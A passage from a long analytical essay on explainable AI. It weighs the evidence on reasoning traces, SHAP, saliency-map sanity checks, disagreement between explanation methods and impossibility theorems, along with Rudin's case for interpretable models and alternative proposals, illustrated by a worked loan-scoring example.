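| Later explanation for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Their figures only partly support this. The full reasoning made readers more likely to accept correct answers and barely changed how often they accepted wrong ones. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points, but with some 100 judgements per group, that difference could easily be chance. Readers accepted wrong answers least often with the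 two-sided explanation, though it was no better overall than the full reasoning.

Readers may not examine the reasoning closely. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) introduced omissions, contradictions and invented details into models' reasoning about moral scenarios and showed it to 800 people. Participants often trusted reasoning when they agreed with its conclusion, even when it was flawed. A confident tone made them less likely to scrutinise the reasoning, but barely changed how much they agreed with it or said they trusted it.

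People also tend to prefer explanations that are further removed from the model's original reasoning. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants found summaries and explanations written afterwards easier to understand than DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning. Palod and colleagues' participants said that 56.5% of the full reasoning texts and 83% of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. DeepSeek-R1 produced the answers, but a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations afterwards.

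## What an explanation reveals about the model

Someone who reads an explanation usually wants to know more than why the model produced one output. A developer may want to know which features the model relies on, and a rejected applicant may want to know how the model would treat a changed application. Whether an explanation supports conclusions about these questions depends on how many different models could have the same explanation.

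### Same outputs, different features

Suppose a second lender copies the loan model but uses the parking permit in place of the postcode. If $K$ is 1 for applicants with a permit, the two models are

$$f_1=0.2+0.3\,ID+0.4\,P,\qquad f_2=0.2+0.3\,ID+0.4\,K$$

The applicants with permits are exactly those who live in the favoured postcodes, so the two models give every real applicant the same score, and each has a fidelity of 1 to the other. But if the council began selling permits to outsiders, buying one would raise an outsider's score by 0.4 with the second lender and not at all with the first. No test on past records could show which model a lender was using, because the records contain no outsider with a permit.

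Real models differ in similar ways. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP values of models that made the same predictions, in 93,510 pairs across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the pairs, the rank correlation between the two lists of features was below 0.5. Explanations usually agreed between models of the same type but often differed between tree-based and linear models, partly because a linear model cannot represent interactions such as the one between income and debt. In one example, both types rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main reason is prior convictions for the tree-based model and age for the linear one.

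SHAP may have described both models correctly. Two models can make the same yes-or-no prediction from different scores, and SHAP explains the scores. The result therefore shows that matching decisions are weak evidence of matching reasons, not that SHAP is unfaithful.

### Sanity checks for saliency maps

A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, usually drawn as a heat map over the pixels. Researchers often preferred methods whose maps looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the maps depended on the model at all.

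One test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back, and compares the saliency maps before and after. The other trains a network on randomly shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise the labels of its training images but does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network. If the map for a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

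Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed when the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. Integrated Gradients had mixed results, because the outline of a bird was still visible in its map after several blocks of the network were given random weights, but the pattern of positive and negative attributions had changed completely. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that looking at the maps is a poor way to judge them.

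Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, later questioned these tests. They pointed out that a picture of one handwritten digit on a plain background contains nothing but the digit to highlight, whatever the network has learned. They designed tasks in which a trained network had to use something more specific, such as whether the bottom half of a digit was missing or which of two objects determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but they think the original tests may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

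Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise scores extremely well on these checks, because two random maps have little in common. This favours plain gradients, whose maps are noisy. They also showed that even a faithful map should keep some similarity after randomisation. If the network's lower layers ignore a patch of lake, the upper layers cannot respond to it, so the map should leave the lake blank even after the upper layers are randomised. When they instead blurred parts of the image and measured how the output changed, guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients.

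*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) largely supports the original pattern, since every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomisation. Researchers still use the check, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic and reports that one method, SplitLRP, ranked pixels almost identically before and after the last three layers were randomised. Sarpong and Commey say that passing the check is necessary but not sufficient. Binder and colleagues' argument supports a narrower requirement, that an explanation should change as much as the model's behaviour does.

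Explanations can also change when the model's behaviour does not. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, cite work in which a constant shift in the input data altered several kinds of saliency map although the network's predictions stayed the same. The settings of a single method can also change the explanation. Occlusion covers part of an image and measures the change in the model's output. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, notes that the attributions vary with how the analyst covers the image.

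### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers could not be compared, so they looked at the top-ranked features, their order and their signs. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

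Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T_k(E_a)\cap T_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

where $T_k(E)$ is the set of the $k$ features with the largest values, ignoring sign. Three stricter measures count a shared feature only if it also has the same rank, the same sign, or both. The other two compare the order of features that the user chooses, by rank correlation or by the share of pairs in the same order.

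They applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods to models trained on four kinds of data.

| Data | Prediction | Disagreement between methods |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: 4,937 defendants, 7 features | High or low risk score | With a neural network, 10 of 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants |
| German Credit: 1,000 applicants, 20 features | High or low credit risk | Generally stronger than for COMPAS |
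| AG News: 127,600 sentences | Topic | For most pairs, under 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank |
| Images of everyday objects | Type of object | LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over image segments; Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had 0.001 over pixels |

On the COMPAS data, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input, agreed closely with plain gradients. Integrated Gradients agreed closely with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two pairs of methods disagreed with each other. Disagreement tended to be greater with more features, and was similar or greater for neural networks compared with logistic regression.

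Some of this disagreement occurs even when both methods are correct. For the refused applicant in the loan example, the gradient for debt is +0.3, because low debt would raise the score, while the SHAP value is −0.1125, because the current high debt lowers it. Postcode has opposite signs for the same reason. The two methods agree on the top two features and their order, but their sign agreement is zero. A data scientist who saw only the coloured bars might conclude that one method was broken.

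Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions to 25 people, mostly experienced users of such methods. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in 7.0%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and almost as many concerned which explanation better matched intuition. The second reason is worrying because people who choose by intuition favour plausible explanations and would pass over one that revealed something unexpected about the model.

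Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Half resolved them with personal rules of thumb, such as ease of implementation, and 36% described no way of resolving them. Only 14% suggested measuring a property such as fidelity. The group is very small, but these answers suggest that when methods conflict, the explanation someone receives may depend on an analyst's habits.

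*GRANITE* (2026) looks for groups of inputs on which explanations agree. It traces disagreement between comparable methods to how they replace missing features and how they handle interactions. In the loan model, debt has no effect on low earners' scores, which are given by $0.2+0.4P$. Within that group, gradients, SHAP and a linear surrogate all give debt a value of zero. Their values for debt differ only when an analyst includes high earners.

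*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This could help if it produced simpler models, but agreement does not prove that the explanations are correct, since the methods may all miss the same things. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* accordingly treats disagreement as a warning but does not take agreement to mean that nothing is wrong.

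### What feature attributions cannot settle

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. A method is linear if, for a model that only adds up separate contributions from each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's contribution.

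Imagine that a user sees an applicant's attributions and has to decide between two possibilities, for instance that the score rises with income near the applicant's current income or that it falls. Specificity is the user's worst-case chance of being right among models of the first kind, and sensitivity is the worst-case chance among models of the second kind. The theorem says that, for any rule the user applies to the attributions,

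$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 for both. The attributions therefore guarantee nothing better than guessing.

The proof requires a baseline that includes inputs outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a baseline consisting of the training data does. It also requires a class of possible models rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with flexible behaviour outside it. Moderately large neural networks are rich enough, but linear models are not, and attributions do reveal how linear models behave.

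A model with one feature shows how the proof works. Suppose a lender's score depends only on income and averages 0.4 over all applicants. Someone with a score of 0.6 has an attribution of +0.2, because completeness requires the attribution to equal the score minus the average. The score could be rising or falling at that person's income, as long as scores at other incomes bring the average to 0.4. A positive attribution for income therefore does not guarantee that earning more would raise the score.

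Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to recourse and to spurious features, which a model should ignore. An attribution of zero does not show that the model ignores a feature. They cite a clinical study whose authors took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's results. Plain gradients do better for questions about sufficiently small changes, because distant inputs cannot affect them.

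Since the theorem concerns the worst case, SHAP could still work well on the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing, both at finding the direction in which to change a feature and at identifying which features the output was sensitive to. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, though nobody could have predicted which method would work on which dataset, and they did no better than guessing on images.

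They recommend asking the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters near an applicant, an analyst can try $n$ random values of it within a distance $\delta$. If the output cannot change faster than a rate $L$, the chance of detecting an effect of size $\varepsilon$ is at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

and there are no false alarms. With $L=1$, five queries have a 92% chance of detecting a change of 0.01 in the output within a distance of 0.05. For ten features together, the number rises to roughly 20,000. The guarantee does not cover the lender's thousand trees, whose output changes in jumps, and a refused applicant can rarely submit even five queries.

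*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but also shows that attributions to whole groups can succeed where attributions to single features fail. Grouping also helps in the loan model, where the SHAP value for debt understates the effect of paying it off. If income and debt share one attribution, it rises from −0.075 to +0.225 when the applicant pays off the debt, matching the full 0.3 rise in the score, but the applicant no longer sees how much debt alone contributed.

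### Which models remain possible

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther and colleagues ask a more general question, which also applies to gradients, anchors and counterfactuals. They start with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of models that the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees. Learning the output for one input $x_0$ rules out every model that gives a different output. Learning the explanation $E$ may rule out more:

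$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}=\{h\in\mathcal{F}: h(x_0)=f(x_0)\},\qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}=\{h\in\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}: E(h,x_0)=E(f,x_0)\}$$

If an input has several valid explanations, as with counterfactuals, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ contains the models for which the given one would be valid.

It isn't enough for the explanation to remove a few models. The gradient of a decision tree is zero almost everywhere, so learning that it is zero rules out only trees with a split exactly at the applicant's values. The remaining trees can still make any predictions about other people. Günther and colleagues therefore draw a random sample $S$ of other inputs and list the combinations of outputs that the models in each set could give. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples, there is some chance that it shortens the list:

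$$\Pr_S\left(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\right)>0$$

where $|_S$ means that only the outputs on the sample count. An explanation that fails this test for every sample size has told the recipient nothing about how the model treats anyone else.

A gradient can fail the test even when it is exactly right. Let $x$ be income in units of €10,000, and compare two scoring models:

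$$f_1(x)=0.1x,\qquad f_2(x)=0.1x-0.001\sin\bigl(1000(x-3)\bigr)$$

Two models can both give a score of 0.3 to an applicant who earns €30,000, and never differ by more than 0.001 at any income, yet have very different gradients at €30,000. Say the gradient per €10,000 is +0.1 for the first model and −0.9 for the second. An applicant who relied on the second gradient would expect a €1,000 raise to lower the score by 0.09, but it would increase the score by about 0.01. A tiny ripple in a model's scores can produce any gradient at a single point, so a recipient who cannot rule out ripples learns nothing from the gradient about scores at other incomes.

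Limiting how quickly the gradient can change solves the problem. If the lender guarantees that the gradient changes by at most 0.02 for every €10,000, a gradient of 0.1 at €30,000 means the score at €40,000 must be between 0.39 and 0.41. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for the other methods, assuming the data can fall anywhere in the input space.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
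|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on the gradient's size; all polynomials | Functions with limits on the gradient's size and rate of change; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP, marginal version | Trees of any depth; sums of such trees with one feature each | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with a precision between 0 and 1 | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
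| Anchor with a precision of 1 | – | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with a limited rate of change, if the provider also reports the counterfactual's score |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions |

The SHAP result is surprising for sums of one-feature trees, because SHAP correctly recovers what each feature contributes to the applicant's score in such a model. But a deep tree can give different outputs for the applicant's exact income and an income one euro higher, so we can't infer anything about other applicants from the correct contribution. SHAP can fail for much simpler functions if two features, like the postcode and the permit, always have the same value. Changing the model's outputs for impossible applicants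 could then change its SHAP values without changing its outputs for any real applicant.

A nearest counterfactual is informative because every input closer to the original must get the original decision, so the recipient knows the outcome for a whole region of inputs. In practice, few counterfactuals are guaranteed to be the nearest. If an anchor has a precision of 1, everyone who satisfies its rule gets the same decision. If its precision is 0.95, the recipient knows that there are exceptions but not who they are.

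The negative results still hold for any finite number of explanations, although for anchors they hold only if the rules do not overlap. The results depend on a strict standard of proof, under which a model remains possible until an explanation excludes it with certainty. Someone who has seen a thousand consistent explanations could reasonably think a wildly irregular model unlikely, but Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic arguments to future research.

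The definition used by Günther and colleagues is also easy to satisfy, since an explanation counts as informative if it rules out a single pattern of predictions. Limiting the depth of decision trees makes their explanations informative, but the proof uses samples of about $2^K$ inputs for trees of depth $K$, which is more than a billion at a depth of 30. A lender could truthfully call its explanation informative in this sense even if an applicant could conclude almost nothing from it. Günther and colleagues say that an explanation must be informative to be useful, but that this is not sufficient. Their work covers only tabular data.

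The lender should state what is known about the model's complexity or stability along with the explanation. Günther and colleagues conjecture that explanations can be useful for every input only if the model is already simple. Their results support this for tabular data, which helps Rudin's case for simple models. But a model whose output changes slowly could still have too many parameters for anyone to read.

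### From the model to the world

Scientists often explain a model because they want to understand what it predicts, such as a disease or a recession. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly reliable model and a perfectly faithful explanation are not enough for this. Reliability means the model's predictions match the outcomes, and faithfulness means the explanation matches the model. Neither requires the model to reach its predictions in the way that the phenomenon produces its outcomes.

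A reliable model and a faithful explanation of it do not justify causal claims. The pneumonia model correctly predicted low risk for asthma patients, and an explanation that cited their asthma would have been faithful, but their treatment was what protected them. The two loan models predict equally well, yet faithful explanations of them would cite different features. A researcher who treated those features as causes could conclude from one model that postcodes affect default and from the other that parking permits do.

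A more detailed explanation of a network is still about the network rather than the phenomenon it models. Oh and Jin say this is also true of the circuits that mechanistic interpretability researchers describe. To learn about the phenomenon, scientists need other evidence, such as an established theory, similar systems whose workings they already know, or experiments on the phenomenon itself.

Some philosophers reply that a reliable process can justify a belief without resembling its subject. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions. For example, a doctor may be justified in believing that a patient is at high risk because a well-tested model predicts it. But Oh and Jin reject it for claims about mechanisms, because a record of correct predictions is compatible with many mechanisms.

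They also distinguish claims about how something actually happens from claims about how it could happen. An explained model cannot establish the first kind by itself. It can suggest the second, but scientists need outside knowledge to decide which suggestions deserve attention, since some features are useful only because of a quirk in the training data. Similarly, when a lender says "Your postcode raised your predicted risk", the statement may be true of the model even if living there doesn't make anyone less likely to repay.

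### Idealisation, robustness and debugging

One defence of post-hoc explanation is that false assumptions are often useful in science, as when physicists learn from calculations that assume frictionless surfaces. According to Oh and Jin, the philosopher of science Emily Sullivan treats neural networks as highly idealised models that can show how a phenomenon might work. She draws on Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik, who hold that accuracy alone doesn't determine the value of an idealisation. The argument extends naturally to explanations, which are simplified models of a network.

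This is a good reply to the demand that explanations be literally true, but it is less helpful to someone who has to rely on an explanation. A physicist knows roughly when friction matters, but the recipient of a linear surrogate usually does not know where it goes wrong. The refused applicant, for example, could not tell that the global surrogate would be wrong about them once they had paid off the debt. To be useful as an idealisation, an explanation needs a statement of where it holds, which is close to what Günther and colleagues ask for.

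Schuster and Boge propose robustness as a substitute for checking explanations against the truth, which is usually unavailable. Each method should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. Only then does it make sense to compare methods, which should agree about the same case and shouldn't agree when the cases differ. For two cases $z_i$ and $z_j$ with explanations $X(z_i)$ and $X(z_j)$, the conditions on a single method are

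$$d'(z_i,z_j)<\varepsilon\Rightarrow d\bigl(X(z_i),X(z_j)\bigr)<\delta,\qquad d'(z_i,z_j)>\varepsilon'\Rightarrow d\bigl(X(z_i),X(z_j)\bigr)>\delta'$$

where $d'$ measures the distance between cases, including their outputs, $d$ measures the distance between explanations, and the analyst sets the four thresholds to suit the context. A looser version of the second condition allows occasional exceptions. Guided backpropagation's failure in the sanity checks violates a version of this condition for whole models, since the trained and random networks received similar maps.

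In experimental science, a result is more credible if several methods with different weaknesses produce it. Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence because the methods are less independent. Han and colleagues showed that many of them fit a linear model around the input.

Stability can also conflict with usefulness. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that attribution methods whose results vary smoothly with the input can fail to give correct recourse near a decision boundary, where the right advice may change abruptly. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that a consistent explanation is not necessarily correct. They present their criteria as necessary conditions and leave it to future experiments to test how well robust explanations match known correct ones.

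Post-hoc explanation is easiest to defend in debugging and exploration, where people can test what it suggests. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can be useful heuristics for both, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. When LIME highlighted the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, developers could delete the word and rerun the model. Schuster and Boge note that SHAP can sometimes point scientists to possible causes, which experiments can confirm.

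Even in debugging, a suspicious explanation is more useful than a reassuring one. A developer who sees a high attribution for a hospital's watermark on an X-ray can cover the watermark and measure how the model's output changes. A low attribution gives the developer no obvious reason to investigate, although Bilodeau and colleagues' result means the model may still depend on the watermark. To rule that out, the developer has to test the watermark whatever its attribution.

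## Proposals to stop explaining black boxes

If developers have to test a model regardless of its explanation, they might do better to skip the explanation. Two proposals would do this. Rudin wants institutions to replace black boxes with interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, while Afroogh and colleagues would keep the black boxes and have experts verify their outputs. In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025) reply to critics such as Rudin that doctors can benefit from explanations that do not replicate the model's reasoning.

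### Whether an explanation has to be wrong

Rudin argues that an explanation of a true black box must differ from it somewhere, because if a simpler model reproduced everything the black box computes, an institution could use that model instead. If the explanation agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and recipients usually cannot tell whether their own case is among them. Rudin concludes that they can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. She adds that an interpretable model of similar accuracy often exists, so explaining the black box prolongs the use of a model the institution could have replaced.

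The claim that explanations must be wrong holds for surrogates that try to reproduce the whole model, but not for every statement about a model. The loan model's anchor, "high debt and unfavoured postcode", holds without exception, although nobody could reconstruct the formula from it. Rudin gives a similar case in an appendix, where a lender might have hundreds of grounds for refusal, one of which is a recent missed payment together with a high share of delinquent accounts. An applicant who meets that condition needs to see only that ground, because it is enough for a refusal whatever else is in the file.

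A summary can therefore be incomplete without being false. With a black box, it is hard to know whether the summary is true. A lender whose model has a thousand trees would have to prove that the rule holds for every applicant, or test a sample and accept that there may be exceptions. Rudin's premise is more convincing as a claim about what recipients can know than as a claim that every explanation contains an error.

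*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that interpretable models also only approximate the world. It argues that if people accept an imperfect match between a scorecard and reality, they should accept one between an explanation and a black box, provided they know where the two diverge. This overlooks a difference that matters to the applicant. A scorecard may be wrong about who will repay, but it shows exactly how the lender calculated the score, whereas a surrogate can be wrong about the calculation as well as about who will repay.

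### COMPAS and the three rules

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the risk score used in American courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If the effect of age on the score is curved, a linear model will fit it badly, and the model's race term can account for part of the error even if COMPAS does not use race.

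She suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. This change is sensible, and it also shows that a summary can be true without being the same as the model. If Black defendants get higher scores on average, that is worth knowing whether or not the formula contains race.

COMPAS is a poor example for the argument about complexity, though. Experts designed it from surveys, without machine learning. Rudin says its documentation indicates that it would be interpretable if its owner published it, which makes it more like the secret scorecard than the model with a thousand trees.

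It is a better example of a model that courts could replace. The three rules that match its accuracy predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm called CORELS found them in under a minute, using data from Broward County, Florida, by searching for the rule list $f$ that minimises

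$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}\left[f\text{ misclassifies person }i\right]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

where the size is the number of rules. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error on the training data by at least one percentage point.

Anyone who reads the list can see that it predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no criminal record. Being readable doesn't make the rule fair, but a defence lawyer could object to it immediately, whereas a similar pattern in COMPAS might go unnoticed.

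Rudin gives a commercial reason why black boxes survive. A company can charge for a proprietary score, but there is no obvious way to make money from three public rules. Explanations let the company respond to demands for transparency without threatening its product. Her evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. In 2018, FICO held a contest in which entrants were told to build a black box for predicting loan default and then explain it. The organisers had assumed that a black box was necessary, but Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well on FICO's data. A team that included her submitted an additive model and won one of the prizes.

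She proposes a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker rule has the advantage that nobody has to settle in advance how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model, because each organisation would have to measure it.

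### What interpretability costs in accuracy

DARPA's announcement of its explainable AI programme illustrated the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability with a graph that, as Rudin points out, was not based on data. Researchers have since made many comparisons on tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns like a lender's records. In *Challenging the Performance-interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off.

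*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, is less favourable to interpretable models. It rated 16 models on 51 datasets using Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. The best model, a neural network, scored 1569. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model that can include some pairs of features, scored 1292, ahead of random forests at 1201. The 277-point gap means the neural network should beat the EBM about 83% of the time. On average, the best method for each dataset had an error 14.4% lower than the EBM's and 6.4% lower than the neural network's. The EBM's score slightly overstates the performance of interpretable models because it comes from a combination of several tuned versions, whereas a single tuned version scored 1236.

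Interpretable models can differ widely in performance. In *XNNTab* (2025), which compares models on seven datasets, logistic regression nearly matched the best black box on one dataset (0.701 against 0.716, where 1 is perfect) but scored far lower on another (0.358 against 0.974), where a neural network designed to be interpretable scored 0.955. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification tasks, so an institution may have to try several. Methods that search for very compact models also took much longer to train. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more work, but thinks a flawed decision is worse than the extra work.

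Some models in these comparisons may not be interpretable in practice. According to Koike (2026), in *BAM*, the curves and contour maps inside EBMs are often too irregular for practitioners to understand. Koike's alternative adds up fifteen simple shapes, each a single smooth peak or valley over two features. On a diabetes dataset it was almost as accurate as an EBM that included pairs of features. On bicycle rentals its typical error was 66.0, compared with 49.4 for the EBM with pairs and 99.8 for an EBM without them. A third more error than the EBM with pairs is a substantial loss of accuracy in exchange for contour maps that people can read. The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability therefore partly returns when interpretability means that people can follow the model.

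Rudin would reply that benchmarks miss the main benefit of interpretable models because they hold the data fixed. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a given dataset. The large improvements came when the team read the models, found mistakes in the data and corrected them. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the effect of reworking the features. The benchmark gap therefore applies to a fixed dataset, but it may overstate the loss for a team that uses what it learns from an interpretable model.

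### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models. For a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, let $L(f)$ be the error of model $f$ and $L^*$ the error of the best model available. The Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as good:

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon=\{f\in\mathcal{F}: L(f)\le L^*+\varepsilon\}$$

A limited amount of data cannot distinguish between all the models that are similarly accurate. Rudin argues that if the set of such models is large and varied enough, it probably includes a simple one. This would explain why very different algorithms often perform about equally well on tabular data. She acknowledges that her argument is a conjecture, because a large set could consist entirely of complicated models.

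Models with equal accuracy can disagree about individuals, so a lender's choice between them may determine whether an applicant near the threshold gets a loan. Rudin regards having this choice as an advantage because experts can select the model that makes most sense. But a rejected applicant cannot tell from even a perfectly readable scorecard why the lender preferred it to an equally accurate one that would have approved them.

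### Images and language

Individual pixels have no meaning, so a short list of features is no use for images. Rudin points instead to prototype networks, which compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. The network computes its result from these similarity scores, and Rudin reports that such models are roughly as accurate as the networks they were built from. However, an ordinary deep network still computes the similarity, so a viewer can see which two patches the model matched but not why it scored them as similar.

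An explanation built into a model is not necessarily faithful. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) gives the example of attention, a component of language models that assigns weights to words. Researchers hoped to read these weights as explanations, but several studies found them unfaithful.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that institutions could still choose between an interpretable model and a black box when Rudin wrote, but that in many fields they no longer can, because no decision tree can do what a language model does. For decisions about benefits, Leonelli proposes that a language model read the claimant's documents and extract facts such as income and residency. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by explicit probabilities, would then calculate eligibility. Experts would design the network in advance, and a claimant could dispute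 a particular fact or link.

This design preserves much of Rudin's position, since the interpretable part makes the decision and the language model only reads and writes. Its weak point is the extraction step, which Leonelli calls unsolved. If the language model misreads a payslip, the network will process the wrong income correctly, although the claimant could see the figure and correct it. Leonelli offers an architecture and a worked scenario, but no experiments. It is hard to see what the interpretable part would be for tasks such as open-ended conversation, where no short list of variables determines the answer.

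### Verifying outputs instead

Afroogh and colleagues think that explaining complex models to users is a mistake in principle. They list thirteen problems, four of which are symptoms: explanations do not reliably produce well-placed trust, they help developers more than users, they sometimes backfire, and they serve people with little technical knowledge worst. Two others are confusions, one between levels of explanation and one between correlation and causation. For example, a loan model may use age only to correct for its effect on other features. An explanation would then list age as important even if age had no relationship with default.

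Five more are false assumptions. Afroogh and colleagues reject the ideas that users need explanations to trust a system, that explanations help them trust it to the right degree, and that AI reasons as people do. They also reject the last two assumptions, which together amount to the idea that computation alone, without experts to check it, produces reliable knowledge.

The remaining two problems are paradoxes. The first is that a detailed explanation is too complicated to understand, while a simple one is unfaithful. The second extends Rudin's argument. If a surrogate matches the black box completely, the black box is unnecessary. If it does not, Afroogh and colleagues say, another model has to explain how the two are related, and so on without end. This regress is not convincing, because finding where two models differ does not require a third. Running both the loan formula and its linear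 surrogate shows that the surrogate makes the wrong decision for one combination out of eight.

Afroogh and colleagues want to replace explanations with oversight by experts in each field, who would develop standard tests, certify a system's performance, keep audit trails and challenge its outputs. Ordinary users would rely on those experts, as patients rely on their doctors. Developers could still use LIME or SHAP for debugging. The proposal suits cases where the right answer eventually becomes known. Afroogh and colleagues cite a sepsis model that turned out to detect hospital routines instead of the disease. Tests in hospitals with different routines could have revealed this.

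Lending decisions are harder to verify, because a lender finds out whether its borrowers repay but never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. An expert could review each refusal, but would need reasons for upholding it, and the applicant could fairly ask to hear them.

Certification would also not reveal an incorrect entry in the applicant's file. Nor would it show whether the model relies on postcodes, because reliability in Oh and Jin's sense concerns only outcomes. An applicant whom the lender was right to refuse would still want to know what to change before applying again, although Afroogh and colleagues say that a system that was always right would need no explanation in practice. Their programme lets qualified experts challenge outputs but leaves the applicant dependent on those experts.

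### Explanations that help without copying the model

Hatherley and colleagues defend the more modest aim of functional understanding, which means that doctors can predict how a system's outputs respond to changes in the input without knowing how it works inside. They cite one study in which explanations improved such predictions, and another in which radiologists working with AI identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with saliency maps than without. They add that explanations can help doctors justify their own decisions, especially alongside information about who built the system, how reliable it is and where it fails. Like the defenders of written reasoning, they ask why models should meet a higher standard than human experts, who also rationalise.

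Their footnote suggests an answer for some recipients. In it, a manager rejects a proposal and blames the budget, but is really worried about losing influence. The budget may be a good reason, yet finding more money would not change the decision. A refused applicant given this kind of explanation could spend a year paying off debts and still be refused. A radiologist is better protected, because they can examine the scan itself and the map only suggests where to look.

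The defence answers the claim that an explanation must copy the model to be useful. But the radiology result comes from comparing a black box with and without explanations, so the defence does not answer Rudin's claim that institutions could replace the model. To address her claim, researchers would also have to test an interpretable model of similar accuracy, where one exists, and a black box accompanied only by its error rates.

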